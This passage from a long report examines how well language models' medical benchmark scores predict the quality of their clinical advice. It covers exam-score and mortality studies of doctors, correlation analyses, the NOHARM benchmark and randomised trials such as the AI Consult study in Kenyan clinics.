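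Real changes are harder to measure because each is the difference between two imprecise scores. In Schultzberg's worked example, with reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, a true squared correlation of 0.6 appears as 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24. Subtracting the estimated error variance from each measure before calculating the correlation removes most of this bias. But even with 200 simulated updates, the corrected estimate of a true value of 0.5 was typically off by 0.17 when the errors were as large as the real differences. A medical linking study is unlikely to have anywhere near 200 updates with panel ratings.

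Schultzberg also calculated when a developer could approve an update from its score alone. In a hypothetical customer support program, the score was a fairly good predictor, with a squared correlation of 0.6. The score had to rise by 2.94 points before the risk of releasing a useless or harmful update fell to 10%. The rule approved 14% of updates and rejected 6%, and the other 80% needed a direct test.

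He then applied the method to 183 real changes to news headlines, using an AI model's rating of how clearly each headline described its article to predict clicks. The corrected squared correlation was 0.023. The rule would have approved a headline change only if the rating rose by at least 134 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale. This is unsurprising, since clear headlines are not necessarily popular, and it suggests that the method can detect an unsuitable score.

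The updates in such an analysis have to be comparable, because a relationship found among larger models with more general training may not hold for a model that has practised thousands of exam questions. Researchers with an open model can test this by training several copies with different amounts of exam practice and having the panel rate the advice of each. The relationship may also differ between groups of patients, so a study with enough cases should report results by disease. *SurroPilot* notes that some surrogates in cancer work much better in certain molecular subgroups than in others.

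If a hospital starts accepting updates based on their benchmark scores, it should still send a random sample of those updates to the panel. Otherwise, it won't notice if higher scores stop predicting better advice.

### Checklist and decisive results

Before the study:

1. State which claim it tests and what result would support it.
2. Choose about 30 models from as many makers as possible, including those a hospital might buy.
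3. Calculate the expected reliability of both measures, and add questions or patients if either is low.
4. Fix the settings, the rule for refusals, the main analysis and the exclusions, and publish them.

During the study:

1. Run every model on both tests with the same version and settings.
2. Add new benchmark questions to detect leaks, and versions with altered options to detect cues.
3. Hide each model's identity from the panel, and check any AI judge against the panel for each maker.

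In the analysis:

1. Plot the results by maker and type of model before calculating a correlation.
2. Report the interval, the slope, and the correlation before and after correcting for measurement error.
3. Predict the ratings of makers left out of the fit, and compare the benchmark with release date and general ability.
4. For claims about training, analyse the changes between versions.

The table uses a correlation of 0.5 as the threshold for the ranking claim. At that value, the higher-scoring of two models gives the better advice in about two thirds of pairs, and a hospital could reasonably require a higher correlation.

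| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| A score above a certain mark guarantees good advice | Many models from different makers pass the mark, and the panel's ratings of all of them are clearly above the minimum standard | A model passes the mark but its advice is clearly below the standard |
| The higher-scoring model usually gives the better advice | The whole interval is above 0.5, and the relationship holds for makers left out of the fit and among the leading models | The whole interval is below 0.5, although both measures were reliable and the scores well spread |
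| Raising the score improves advice | Larger gains on the benchmark go with larger improvements in advice, including after exam practice | Scores rise substantially over many updates while advice stays the same or gets worse |

With 30 independent models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation between benchmark scores and recommendation quality lies entirely above 0.5 only if the observed correlation is at least 0.73, and entirely below 0.5 only if it is 0.17 or less. A study that finds a correlation of 0.4 therefore can't establish whether the true correlation is above or below 0.5.

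## What the correlations found so far show

Much of the confidence in exam scores comes from their use with doctors, who must pass exams before they can treat patients alone. Several studies have found that the patients of higher-scoring doctors are slightly less likely to die. For language models, the evidence consists mainly of comparisons with answer keys and expert ratings. In these comparisons, benchmark accuracy is moderately correlated with clinical performance, but scores on school mathematics problems predict that performance almost as well as medical exam scores do.

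### Exam scores and deaths among doctors' patients

Norcini and colleagues (2014), in *The relationship between licensing examination performance and the outcomes of care*, studied 60,958 hospital stays in Pennsylvania for heart attack or heart failure. The 2,525 doctors in charge had all graduated from medical schools outside the United States and had taken Step 2 Clinical Knowledge, part of the US Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), on which MedQA's US questions are based. After adjusting for how ill the patients were and for differences between doctors and hospitals, the researchers found that each additional standard deviation of exam score (about 20 points) was associated with a 4% lower risk of dying in hospital. For example, if 100 of every 1,000 patients died under doctors with average scores, about 96 would die under doctors who scored one standard deviation higher.

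A later study by Norcini's group covered nearly 200,000 stays for five common conditions, according to USMLE's *New Study* (2023). Abulela, Jurich and colleagues reanalysed its data in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* (2025), using a method that accounts for similarities between patients of the same doctor or hospital. Their sample had 150,907 patients, 1,744 doctors and 170 hospitals. Each standard deviation increase in exam score was associated with odds of death (deaths divided by survivals) 0.94 times as high, with a 95% interval of 0.89 to 0.99. At the sample's death rate of 2.66%, that would mean about 25.1 deaths per 1,000 patients instead of 26.6. The earlier analysis had found nearly the same effect, but it used the same records, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

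An odds ratio is hard to compare with the correlations that researchers report for models, but the published figures allow a rough conversion. The logarithm of the odds of death fell by 0.06 for each standard deviation of score, and the remaining variance between doctors was about 0.20 on the same scale. Ignoring the minus sign, the correlation between a doctor's score and underlying death rate is then about

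0.06 / √(0.06² + 0.20) = 0.13.

The interval for the odds ratio corresponds to correlations from about 0.02 to 0.25. At a correlation of 0.13, the higher-scoring of two doctors at the same hospital would have the lower underlying patient death rate in about 54% of pairs. The data included only practicing doctors, and including people who had failed the exam would probably raise the correlation. Patients of doctors who had trained abroad had 17% lower odds of dying than patients of US graduates, a gap about three times as large as the one associated with a standard deviation of exam score.

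Board certification exams, which doctors take after their specialist training, show a similar pattern. Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024), in *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, compared scores on these exams with the ratings trainees receive at the end of their hospital training. The data covered half a million hospital stays under nearly 7,000 newly trained doctors, according to *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024) from the American Board of Internal Medicine, which runs the exam. Higher exam scores were associated with fewer deaths and readmissions, but the training ratings were not associated with either.

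That second finding matters for anyone who validates a model against expert opinion, because a human rating may be no closer to patients' outcomes than an exam score. The training ratings were general assessments of a doctor, and a blinded panel that rates specific recommendations may well predict outcomes better, but this needs to be tested by comparing the panel's ratings with outcomes.

A 2025 study of more than 260,000 hospital stays compared doctors at the same hospital by their scores on ABIM's continuing assessment, which doctors take after qualifying (ABIM, *Higher Scores on the LKA Associated with Reduced Post-Hospitalization Death and Readmissions*, 2025). Almanac, a publication on doctors' continuing education, reports that deaths within seven days were 8% lower for doctors in the top quarter of scores than for those in the bottom quarter, or 4.1 fewer deaths per 1,000 stays. The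 stays took place in the two years before the doctors took the assessment, according to ABIM, so the study shows an association with past care and doesn't test whether scores predict later care.

None of these studies shows that knowing the exam material is what saved patients. *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance*, a study of British exams, notes that Norcini and colleagues imply a causal relationship without discussing causality directly. It also quotes their reason why causality is hard to establish, which is that nobody can randomise patients to high-scoring and low-scoring doctors. High scores may partly reflect careful preparation and checking, habits that would help patients whatever the exam asked. Much of the research also comes from the organisations that run the exams. Still, the samples are large and the results point the same way, so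 a small association is credible.

### From doctors to models

The doctors in the Pennsylvania data had all spent years treating patients under supervision. They had learned to find a result in a long record, notice when a patient looked worse than the chart suggested, and ask for help. Their exam scores could be useful without measuring those skills because all the doctors being compared already had them. A model that scores well may lack them. GPT-3.5 could answer many exam questions, but in the Berlin heart-valve study it gave no usable choice in more than half of its attempts at the original reports.

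Scores may also measure different things in doctors and models. Doctors mostly haven't seen their exam questions before, whereas a model may have been trained on the questions in a public benchmark. If careful habits explain part of the association among doctors, there is little reason to expect a model to acquire those habits from training on thousands of practice questions.

However, the correlation should be much higher than the doctors' 0.13 in a comparison across the full range of language models. Licensed doctors are a fairly uniform group, while models range from ones that barely beat guessing on MedQA to ones that answer nearly everything correctly. The higher correlation would come mostly from separating weak models from strong ones.

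### Benchmark scores and 702 clinical evaluations

The earlier figure of 0.59 comes from Kim and Yoon (2025), in *Questioning Our Questions*. They searched for studies published between January 2023 and January 2025 that tested at least three language models on clinical tasks. From 168 studies they collected 702 results for 85 models on 195 tasks, and they gathered the same models' benchmark scores from papers, technical reports and model descriptions. For each task, they calculated the rank correlation between the models' benchmark scores and their clinical performance, and they gave somewhat more weight to tasks with more test cases.

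They also calculated Kendall's tau, another measure of agreement between two rankings. It equals the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, (tau + 1) / 2 gives the share of pairs in the same order, which is easier for a buyer to use. The last column of the table shows this share.

| Benchmark | Content | Rank correlation with clinical performance | Pairs in the same order |
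|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical licensing exams | 0.588 | 76% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 0.540 | 73% |
| MedMCQA | Medical entrance exams | 0.539 | 74% |
| HumanEval | Short programming problems | 0.524 | 73% |
| PubMedQA | Research abstracts | 0.390 | 66% |
| MMLU Anatomy | Anatomy questions | 0.297 | 63% |

MedQA had the highest correlation of the 15 benchmarks, and PubMedQA ranked fourteenth. Kim and Yoon write that MedMCQA and several other medical sets outperformed the general benchmarks, but their chart shows GSM8K, a general benchmark, in sixth place, just ahead of MedMCQA. GSM8K and HumanEval also had higher Kendall's tau values than the clinical knowledge, college medicine and professional medicine sets from MMLU, a large collection of subject exams.

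GSM8K tests school arithmetic, not medicine, so its correlation with clinical performance presumably reflects general ability. The same is probably true of much of MedQA's correlation, since MedQA's average rank correlation was higher with the general benchmarks (0.87) than with the other medical ones (0.81). The reason for these correlations doesn't matter to a buyer who only wants to rank models. But the small gap between MedQA's and GSM8K's correlations with clinical performance gives little support to the idea that MedQA measures specifically medical skill that carries over to patients.

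At least two things could explain PubMedQA's low correlation. First, its questions test whether a model can infer an abstract's conclusion, which differs from most clinical tasks, and its average correlation with the other medical benchmarks was only 0.48. Second, models' scores on it tend to be close together and its labels are imperfect, both of which lower its correlations. Someone who chose between two of these models by their PubMedQA scores would have picked the one with better clinical performance about two times in three, compared with half the time by guessing.

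The correlation with MedQA also varied with the kind of clinical task:

| Clinical task | Number of tasks | Rank correlation with MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 5 | 0.80 |
| Clinical knowledge | 25 | 0.70 |
| Diagnosis | 26 | 0.70 |
| Answering patients | 7 | 0.52 |
| Overall management | 14 | 0.48 |
| Information extraction | 13 | 0.28 |

MedQA scores had a correlation of 0.80 with performance on treatment tasks, and Kim and Yoon conclude from this that MedQA aligns strongly with treatment skills. But those tasks involve recommending or assessing a plan for a clinical scenario that someone has already described. Advice based on a full patient record also requires the model to find the relevant facts, and on tasks of that kind the correlation was 0.28. The correlation was 0.48 for overall management, which includes long-term care and is closer to a care path than a single treatment question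 is.

### How much weight the 0.59 can bear

The main problem with the treatment figure is the small number of models. Tasks in the dataset had an average of 3.6 models, and with three models and no ties, a rank correlation can only be 1, 0.5, -0.5 or -1. Two unrelated rankings of three models will agree perfectly one time in six.

If each of the five treatment tasks had three models and counted equally, the average correlation would be 0.80 when three tasks ranked the models exactly as MedQA did and the other two swapped one pair of neighbours. Reversing one of the three perfect rankings would lower the average to 0.40. With no true relationship, the standard error of an average over five such tasks would be about 0.32, the same as the gap between treatment and overall management. The evidence therefore suggests that MedQA scores are related to performance on treatment questions, but it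 can't show that the relationship is stronger than for other clinical tasks.

The same caution applies to the correlations by specialty, which range from 0.87 for orthopaedics and procedures (nine tasks) to 0.45 for cancer (eight tasks) and 0.38 for general internal medicine (22 tasks). Some specialties may be more exam-like than others, but chance could explain much of the range.

The overall correlation is based on more data, though apparently on fewer than half of the 195 tasks. The breakdown by data source covers 94 tasks, and the size-weighted average of its categories is 0.588, the same as the headline figure for MedQA. With 94 tasks, this average is clearly above zero, but the difference of 0.048 between MedQA and GSM8K is less certain. With three models per task, the difference would disappear if GSM8K scores had put one more pair of adjacently ranked models in the right order in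 nine of the 94 tasks.

Many of the "clinical" evaluations were exams. Of the 702 results, 66% came from multiple-choice questions, and the correlation with MedQA was highest, at 0.76, for tasks taken from specialist board exams. It was 0.54 for clinical vignettes, which are short descriptions of a patient. The classification of data sources has no separate category for hospital records. But the correlation was 0.55 for tasks on which people rated the models' answers, close to the 0.60 for multiple-choice tasks. If the overall result came only from comparing exams with exams, the correlation for the human-rated tasks should have been much lower.

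Published sources also lacked 42.4% of the medical benchmark scores, so Kim and Yoon estimated the missing ones from each model's other medical scores. When they hid a tenth of the known scores to check the method, the estimates were off by about two points on average. An error of that size can easily reverse the ranking of two models with similar scores, though it hardly matters when comparing GPT-4 with a small open model. An estimated PubMedQA score may also be partly based on the same model's MedQA score, which would make the two benchmarks harder to distinguish.

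It is also sometimes uncertain which model a study tested, because papers often left out the version of a commercial model. In those cases, Kim and Yoon assumed it was the latest version available three months before a journal received the paper, or six months before a conference published it. When they combined all the evaluations into one clinical score per model, some of the results were odd. For example, Claude 1.1 scored higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much stronger successor. This suggests that the clinical results contain a lot of noise, which tends to pull correlations towards zero.

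Some of these weaknesses make 0.59 too high as an estimate for treatment advice on real records, and others make it too low. The choice of models probably raises it. GPT models supplied 51.7% of the results, and a typical study of that period might have compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 and one other model. GPT-4 usually performed best, which was predictable from the version numbers. The search also ended before most of today's reasoning models existed, so the result is of little use for choosing between leading models in 2026.

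The study also bears on whether training for higher scores improves care. Models fine-tuned for medicine, often on exam-style questions or textbooks, did not perform substantially better on clinical tasks than general models of similar size. Kim and Yoon suggest that the training may have overfitted these models to that kind of material. This is weak evidence, since the specialised and general models differed in other ways, but it does not support using exam practice to improve treatment advice.

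### NOHARM: rated advice on real consultations

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) comes much closer to measuring treatment recommendations. Its benchmark uses 100 real electronic consultations at Stanford, in which primary care doctors asked specialists for advice about a patient. The cases cover ten specialties, including allergy and lung disease.

To build the scoring system, the researchers asked eight language models for good and bad suggestions for each case. After merging duplicates, they had 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a urine test, starting an antibiotic or sending the patient to the emergency department. Three doctors independently rated each action on a nine-point scale for whether its benefits outweighed its harms, and judged how much harm would follow from taking an inappropriate action or omitting a necessary one. For 95.5% of the actions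 they considered appropriate or inappropriate, the three ratings fell within the permitted range.

The December 2025 version tested 31 models and scored their advice in three ways:

- Safety gives points for avoiding harmful errors, including omissions. A mild error costs 1 point, a moderate one 5 and a severe one 25, up to a maximum of 25 points per case. A model that makes one moderate and three mild errors loses 8 points, so its safety score for that case is 1 − 8/25, or 68%.
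- Completeness is the share of cases in which the model recommended every action that the experts considered highly appropriate.
- Restraint is the share of appropriate actions among those recommended, when the alternative is an action of uncertain value.

The researchers then compared these scores with the models' results on public leaderboards. MedQA scores correlated significantly only with restraint, at 0.51. No outside benchmark correlated significantly with completeness. Safety correlated significantly with two general benchmarks. The correlation was 0.61 with GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 0.64 with LMArena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers.

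Restraint is the least reassuring of the three scores for MedQA to predict, because more restraint is not always better. Safety was highest at intermediate levels of restraint. Very cautious models left out actions that patients needed, while very permissive ones recommended too much. Changing the instructions to make models less restrained improved GPT-5's safety but reduced that of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was already less restrained than most. OpenAI's models as a group had high restraint but lower median safety and completeness than the others. A buyer who used MedQA to choose among the 31 models might therefore have picked one that made fewer doubtful suggestions but wasn't any safer.

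The correlations are imprecise. If all 31 models had a MedQA score, the 95% interval around 0.51 would run from about 0.19 to 0.73. Some scores were probably missing, which would widen the interval, because the sample included specialised medical tools that rarely appear on public leaderboards. A non-significant correlation is also weak evidence that there is no relationship. With 31 models, any correlation below about 0.36 would not reach the usual threshold for significance, even before correcting for multiple comparisons.

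MedQA was also at a disadvantage because all but one of the language models had come out within the previous 12 months. Recent models have similar scores near the top of MedQA, and this narrow range lowers its correlation with any other measure. Their scores on GPQA-Diamond and LMArena were probably more spread out. The comparison therefore shows that MedQA is a poor guide to safety among current models, which is what a buyer needs to know, but MedQA might have predicted safety better across a wider range of models.

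Wu and colleagues conclude that general measures of model strength don't reliably predict safety. That is a fair warning, although correlations of 0.61 and 0.64 are not negligible. At those values, the model with the higher general score would be the safer one in about 71% of pairs. As with GSM8K, the general benchmarks predicted safety at least as well as the medical exam did.

The 2026 version of the benchmark tests 45 language models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering. It adds 1,000 variants of the original cases, with details changed that shouldn't affect the advice. All the models did worse on the variants. Across the 20 recent or notable language models and the four clinical tools in the main analysis, the share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. Doing nothing had potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. More than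 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which a multiple-choice exam can hardly detect because the right action is always one of the options.

The clinical tools outperformed the leading general models in this version, whereas general models outperformed two specialist tools in the *Nature Medicine* comparison described earlier. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the two studies may have tested different products. They show how much a ranking can depend on the choice of test.

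In the new version, models' scores on the public cases and on a private set had a correlation of 0.95, which is evidence that the benchmark measures something stable. If the earlier scores were equally reliable, noise in the advice ratings can't explain much of MedQA's weak relationship with safety.

NOHARM still falls short of a test on full patient records. The three doctors who selected the cases looked for ones with enough detail, and reviewers made minor changes or added missing information in 61% of them. All the patients were outpatients, and most of their problems were not urgent. The list of possible actions came from language models, including some of those under test, which could favour models whose suggestions were already on it. The reference standard is a panel's view of what could cause harm, and nobody checked whether patients were actually harmed.

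### Drops in accuracy and missing validation

Even advanced general models were less accurate on MR-Bench, the hospital-data test described earlier, than on exams, but we can't tell from this drop whether the models ranked in the same order on both. Ren and colleagues caution that the usual alternative to exams, having a judge grade open-ended answers, can produce grades that vary with the judge in ways that have little to do with clinical needs.

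Few benchmark developers have tested whether their scores are linked to clinical performance. *Beyond the Leaderboard* classed 42 of the 56 benchmarks it audited as clinical rather than purely academic, but only the one mentioned earlier had any evidence of such a link. Developers of 45% of the benchmarks didn't address the question, and most of the others argued that a link should exist but didn't test for one. The audit relied on each benchmark's own papers, code and website, so it could have missed validation by outsiders. It also covered only benchmarks published by July 2025, before NOHARM appeared.

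### The lack of recorded outcomes

The studies of doctors compared exam scores with patient deaths. Neither Kim and Yoon nor Wu and colleagues did this for models. They judged the models against answer keys and human ratings, so their correlations don't show whether patients would live longer or feel better with a higher-scoring model. *Beyond the Leaderboard* lists comparisons with real clinical data, including patient outcomes, as future work. The estimated outcomes for two sizes of Qwen3 in sepsis are a step toward this, but two models are too few for a correlation.

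The data on doctors give an idea of how large a direct comparison would have to be. Suppose that patients treated on the advice of two models differed as much as the patients of doctors one standard deviation apart, with death rates of 2.66% and 2.51%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level, the number of patients needed for each model is about

7.84 × [*p*₁ × (1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂ × (1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

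where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two death rates. The answer is roughly 160,000 patients per model. Among sepsis patients like those in the Qwen3 study, of whom 15.2% died, the same odds ratio would require about 32,000. A linking study with 30 models would need that many patients for each of them, and doctors would have to be following the models' advice.

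## Testing advice on patients as they are treated

A model that gives good advice on past records still needs testing on current patients. A hospital can first run it without showing doctors its advice, and then compare care with and without the advice in a randomised trial. Only the trial can show whether patients do better when their doctors see the advice.

### Running the model silently

In a silent run, the model reads each patient's record when the treatment decision is being made and writes a recommendation that the treating doctors never see. Suppose the hospital that treated the woman with the 7 cm tumour runs Alder this way at its weekly liver meeting. Alder gets the record as it stands when the meeting starts, so its input excludes later results and nobody has to reconstruct what the doctors knew. The patients are also too recent to appear in the model's training text.

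During a silent run, a researcher can ask the doctors the same day why they decided against an operation, and learn details that old records may leave out, such as that the patient looked frail. The run also exposes practical faults, such as scan reports that reach the model a day after the meeting. *RESPClinBench* (2026), a benchmark for lung medicine, recommends starting with silent or simulated use, testing the exact model version and settings the hospital will use, and repeating the validation after updates.

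The hospital needs a rule for cases where the model flags a danger that the doctors have missed. For example, a doctor outside the treating team could read the most serious warnings the same day and decide whether to pass them on. Researchers should mark the patients whose warnings were passed on, because the model may have influenced their care.

A silent run doesn't show whether following the advice would have helped, because patients still get the treatment their doctors chose. Comparing survival between patients whose treatment matched the advice and patients whose treatment didn't would bring back confounding by indication. Most silent runs are also too small to rule out rare instances of dangerous advice. If a model gives no dangerous advice in *n* cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper end of a 95% interval), which is 1 in 100 after 300 cases.

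### What to randomise

In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients get care informed by the model. The groups should therefore be similar in everything else, including the unrecorded factors that target trial emulation can't balance. The trial tests the model, the software and the clinicians together, so a disappointing result doesn't necessarily mean the advice was bad.

| Unit to randomise | Advantage | Problem |
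|---|---|---|
| Patient | Usually needs the fewest patients | Doctors may apply what they learn from the model to patients in the other group |
| Clinician | Each clinician works in one way throughout | Colleagues talk, and some patients see clinicians from both groups |
| Clinic | Suits a tool that changes how everyone works | Clinics differ, and a trial usually has few of them |

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomised 103 clinicians at 16 Penda Health clinics in and around Nairobi to work with or without an AI tool. They randomised clinicians rather than patients because they judged that a clinician could not realistically alternate between using the tool and not using it. They still had to exclude 306 patients who saw clinicians from both groups, and a configuration error briefly gave some control-group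 clinicians access to the tool. Such mixing makes the groups more alike and can hide a real effect.

Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, so each extra patient adds less information than a patient of a new clinician would. The trial therefore needs more patients, by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*,

where *m* is the number of patients per clinician and *ρ* is the correlation between the outcomes of one clinician's patients. Agweyu and colleagues assumed a design effect of 1.5 with about 90 patients per clinician, which implies a correlation of about 0.006. If the same correlation applied within clinics, randomising 16 clinics with 560 patients each would give a design effect of about 4.

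### Outcomes and sample size

Bilal Mateen, one of the Kenyan trial's leaders, told GeekWire before the trial began that he wanted to know whether the tool reduced "people having to come back with unresolved symptoms", emergency admissions and deaths. Deaths and admissions are rare in primary care, so the team combined them with more common events into a single outcome, treatment failure within 14 days. This outcome also includes returning with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis or an inappropriate prescription. Combining events reduces the number of patients needed, but it gives a return visit for a minor symptom the same weight as a death.

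The team wanted an 80% chance of detecting a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. By the formula at the end of the previous section, each group needs

7.84 × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.99) / 0.01² = 2,313 patients.

Multiplying by the design effect of 1.5 and dividing by 0.9 to allow for losing 10% of patients gives about 3,850 patients per group, or 7,700 in total. The team set a higher target of 9,000.

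The same calculation gives much larger numbers for rarer events. In the trial, about 0.4% of control patients died or went into hospital.

| Rate without the tool | Rate with the tool | Patients needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 7,700 |
| 0.4% | 0.2% | 39,000 |
| 0.4% | 0.3% | 182,000 |

Detecting an increase in the rate of deaths and admissions from 0.3% to 0.4% would take about 182,000 patients. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations in which detecting modest differences in rare events took more than 100,000 patients, and they decided not to extend the trial.

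### Members of the public with a chatbot

Good advice helps only if the user gives the model the relevant facts, reads the answer and acts on it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial that Raman and colleagues analysed when they broke the drop in accuracy into steps. In the trial, 1,298 UK adults each received one or two of ten written scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. They had to choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered.

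The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, alone | Named one while talking to a participant | Chose the right action, alone |
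|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who used these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

Users and models both contributed to the errors. Of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, 16 began with a message that left out important facts, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, only 34% of which were relevant, and users were poor at picking the right ones. When two users described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, one response recommended emergency care and the other recommended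 lying down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues also tested the models on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions. In all 30 combinations of model and scenario, the model's exam score was higher than the share of its users who named a relevant condition. In several cases, the model scored above 80% on the exam questions, but fewer than 20% of its users named a relevant condition. This is strong evidence that a high exam score doesn't guarantee useful help.

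The exam scores were also largely uncorrelated with the users' results, but that finding is less informative about ranking. Three models are too few to test a ranking, and with about 24 questions per scenario, a score of 80% has a margin of error of 16 points, which is enough noise to hide much of any correlation.

Simulated patients, played by a language model, were also a poor substitute for people. They chose the right action in 57.3% of cases and named a relevant condition in 60.7%. Across scenarios, their success at naming conditions was unrelated to that of the human participants.

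The models in this study date from 2024, and newer ones may generate better questions. The participants acted out a scenario without the fear or pain of a real illness. Nobody received treatment as a result of the advice, so the study has no data on patient outcomes.

### Doctors with a chatbot

Doctors should be better than the public at giving a model the relevant facts. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, researchers randomly assigned 92 doctors to answer five written cases with or without GPT-4. Those who used it scored 6.5 points higher. Wu and colleagues ran a newer trial with the consultation cases from NOHARM, the benchmark on which MedQA scores had predicted safety poorly.

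In the United States, 101 generalist physicians each wrote management plans for six cases in April 2026. They could use only conventional resources for two cases, had access to GPT-5.4 for another two, and could use any tool for the other two. The order varied between physicians. An AI grader scored all 606 plans against the experts' ratings.

Physicians wrote better plans when they had access to GPT-5.4 or a free choice of tools, but those with AI help still scored lower than the leading models did alone. Many barely used the assistant. Seventy-two physicians exchanged messages with it in 222 cases, sending an average of 1.8 per case. The assistant often suggested appropriate actions that the physicians left out of their plans.

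Wu and colleagues calculated that if the physicians had added all of GPT-5.4's suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both the physicians and GPT-5.4 as the physicians had used it. The physicians and GPT-5.4 had evidently each found things the other missed. But the scoring also favours combined lists, because most AI plans lost more points for missing actions than for including bad ones, and the physicians' plans probably did too. Physicians may also have left out advice they thought too obvious to write down, and the grader often counted implied actions as omissions.

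The gap was larger between physicians who actually used AI and those who didn't, but AI use was not randomly assigned, and more careful physicians may have been more likely to consult it. The trial measured the quality of written plans and, like the study by Bean and colleagues, did not measure patient outcomes.

### AI Consult in Kenya

The evidence on real patients comes from Penda's clinics. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and see patients on their own, provide most of the care. The clinics' record software includes AI Consult, a tool that sends clinicians' notes to a language model for checking. In the first version, from February 2024, clinicians had to click a button for feedback. The version in the randomised trial used GPT-4o, checked the notes automatically, and showed a green, yellow or red signal.

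*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) came before that trial. According to Devex, a news outlet on global development, OpenAI and Penda studied nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics and reported 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with AI Consult. These are relative reductions, so if 30 in 100 visits had a treatment error without the tool, about 26 would have one with it. Experts identified the errors by reviewing the visits afterwards.

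The randomised trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants who didn't know which group each patient was in phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days. Family doctors, who also didn't know the patients' groups, decided which events counted as treatment failures.

| | With AI Consult | Without AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) |
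| Death or hospital admission | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI Consult, but adjusting for clinic and clinician reversed the difference. The adjusted odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with AI Consult as without it (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). The reversal occurred partly because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic had 329 patients in the AI group and 24 in the control group, while another had 90 and 585. The adjusted result is equivalent to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 13 fewer to one more. A modest benefit is possible, but the interval excludes the halving of failures that the trial was designed to detect.

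Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the visits nevertheless rated the care with AI Consult more highly, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. Outcomes did not clearly improve, perhaps because many primary care patients recover whatever the clinician does and 14 days is too short for some benefits to appear. Michigan Public (2026) describes a Penda clinician who credits the tool with helping her catch an infant's possible heart defect. She would otherwise have sent the child home, and a mistake like that might not cause a treatment failure within two weeks.

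The tool may also have improved the notes more than the care. The reviewers judged the visits from clinicians' notes, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more. The trial found no significant difference in antibiotic or antimalarial prescribing or in the treatment of high blood pressure, although these comparisons involved few patients.

A study at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria supports this explanation. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (2026), had health workers write a care plan, read a language model's feedback and revise the plan if they wished. The health workers changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients. Academic physicians who read the notes afterwards preferred the assisted plans, but physicians at the clinics who assessed the patients independently saw little or no improvement in diagnosis or treatment.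 The feedback led health workers to order fewer malaria tests that would have come back negative, but more negative tests for anaemia and urinary infections.

In a linking study that uses a panel as its reference standard, reviewers who see only the notes may rate a model higher for making the notes look better. So at least some of the panel's ratings should come from physicians who have examined the patient.

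Clinicians in the Kenyan trial also ignored much of the advice. The experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 91.8% of the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. Kucharski describes a separate analysis of almost 1,500 Kenyan visits, in which clinicians ignored just over 60% of the AI's suggested edits to their notes. When they did act, they were more likely to adopt harmful suggestions than beneficial ones, a pattern that the model's average accuracy can't show.

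The trial's abstract calls the assistance "safe", which is too strong. The reviewers attributed no serious harm to the tool, but with 4,693 patients the true rate of such harm could still be as high as about 1 in 1,560. Agweyu and colleagues warn in their discussion that the trial could not establish equal safety.

### Other trials in 2026

Two other trials have tested treatment advice in hospitals, but neither has yet shown whether patients do better. Clinical Trials Arena reports promising results from a language-model tool for sepsis in two emergency departments at the University of California, San Diego. The trial involved 66 physicians and aimed to improve their compliance with recommended sepsis care. Compliance is easier to change than survival, and improving it helps patients only if the recommended care is effective.

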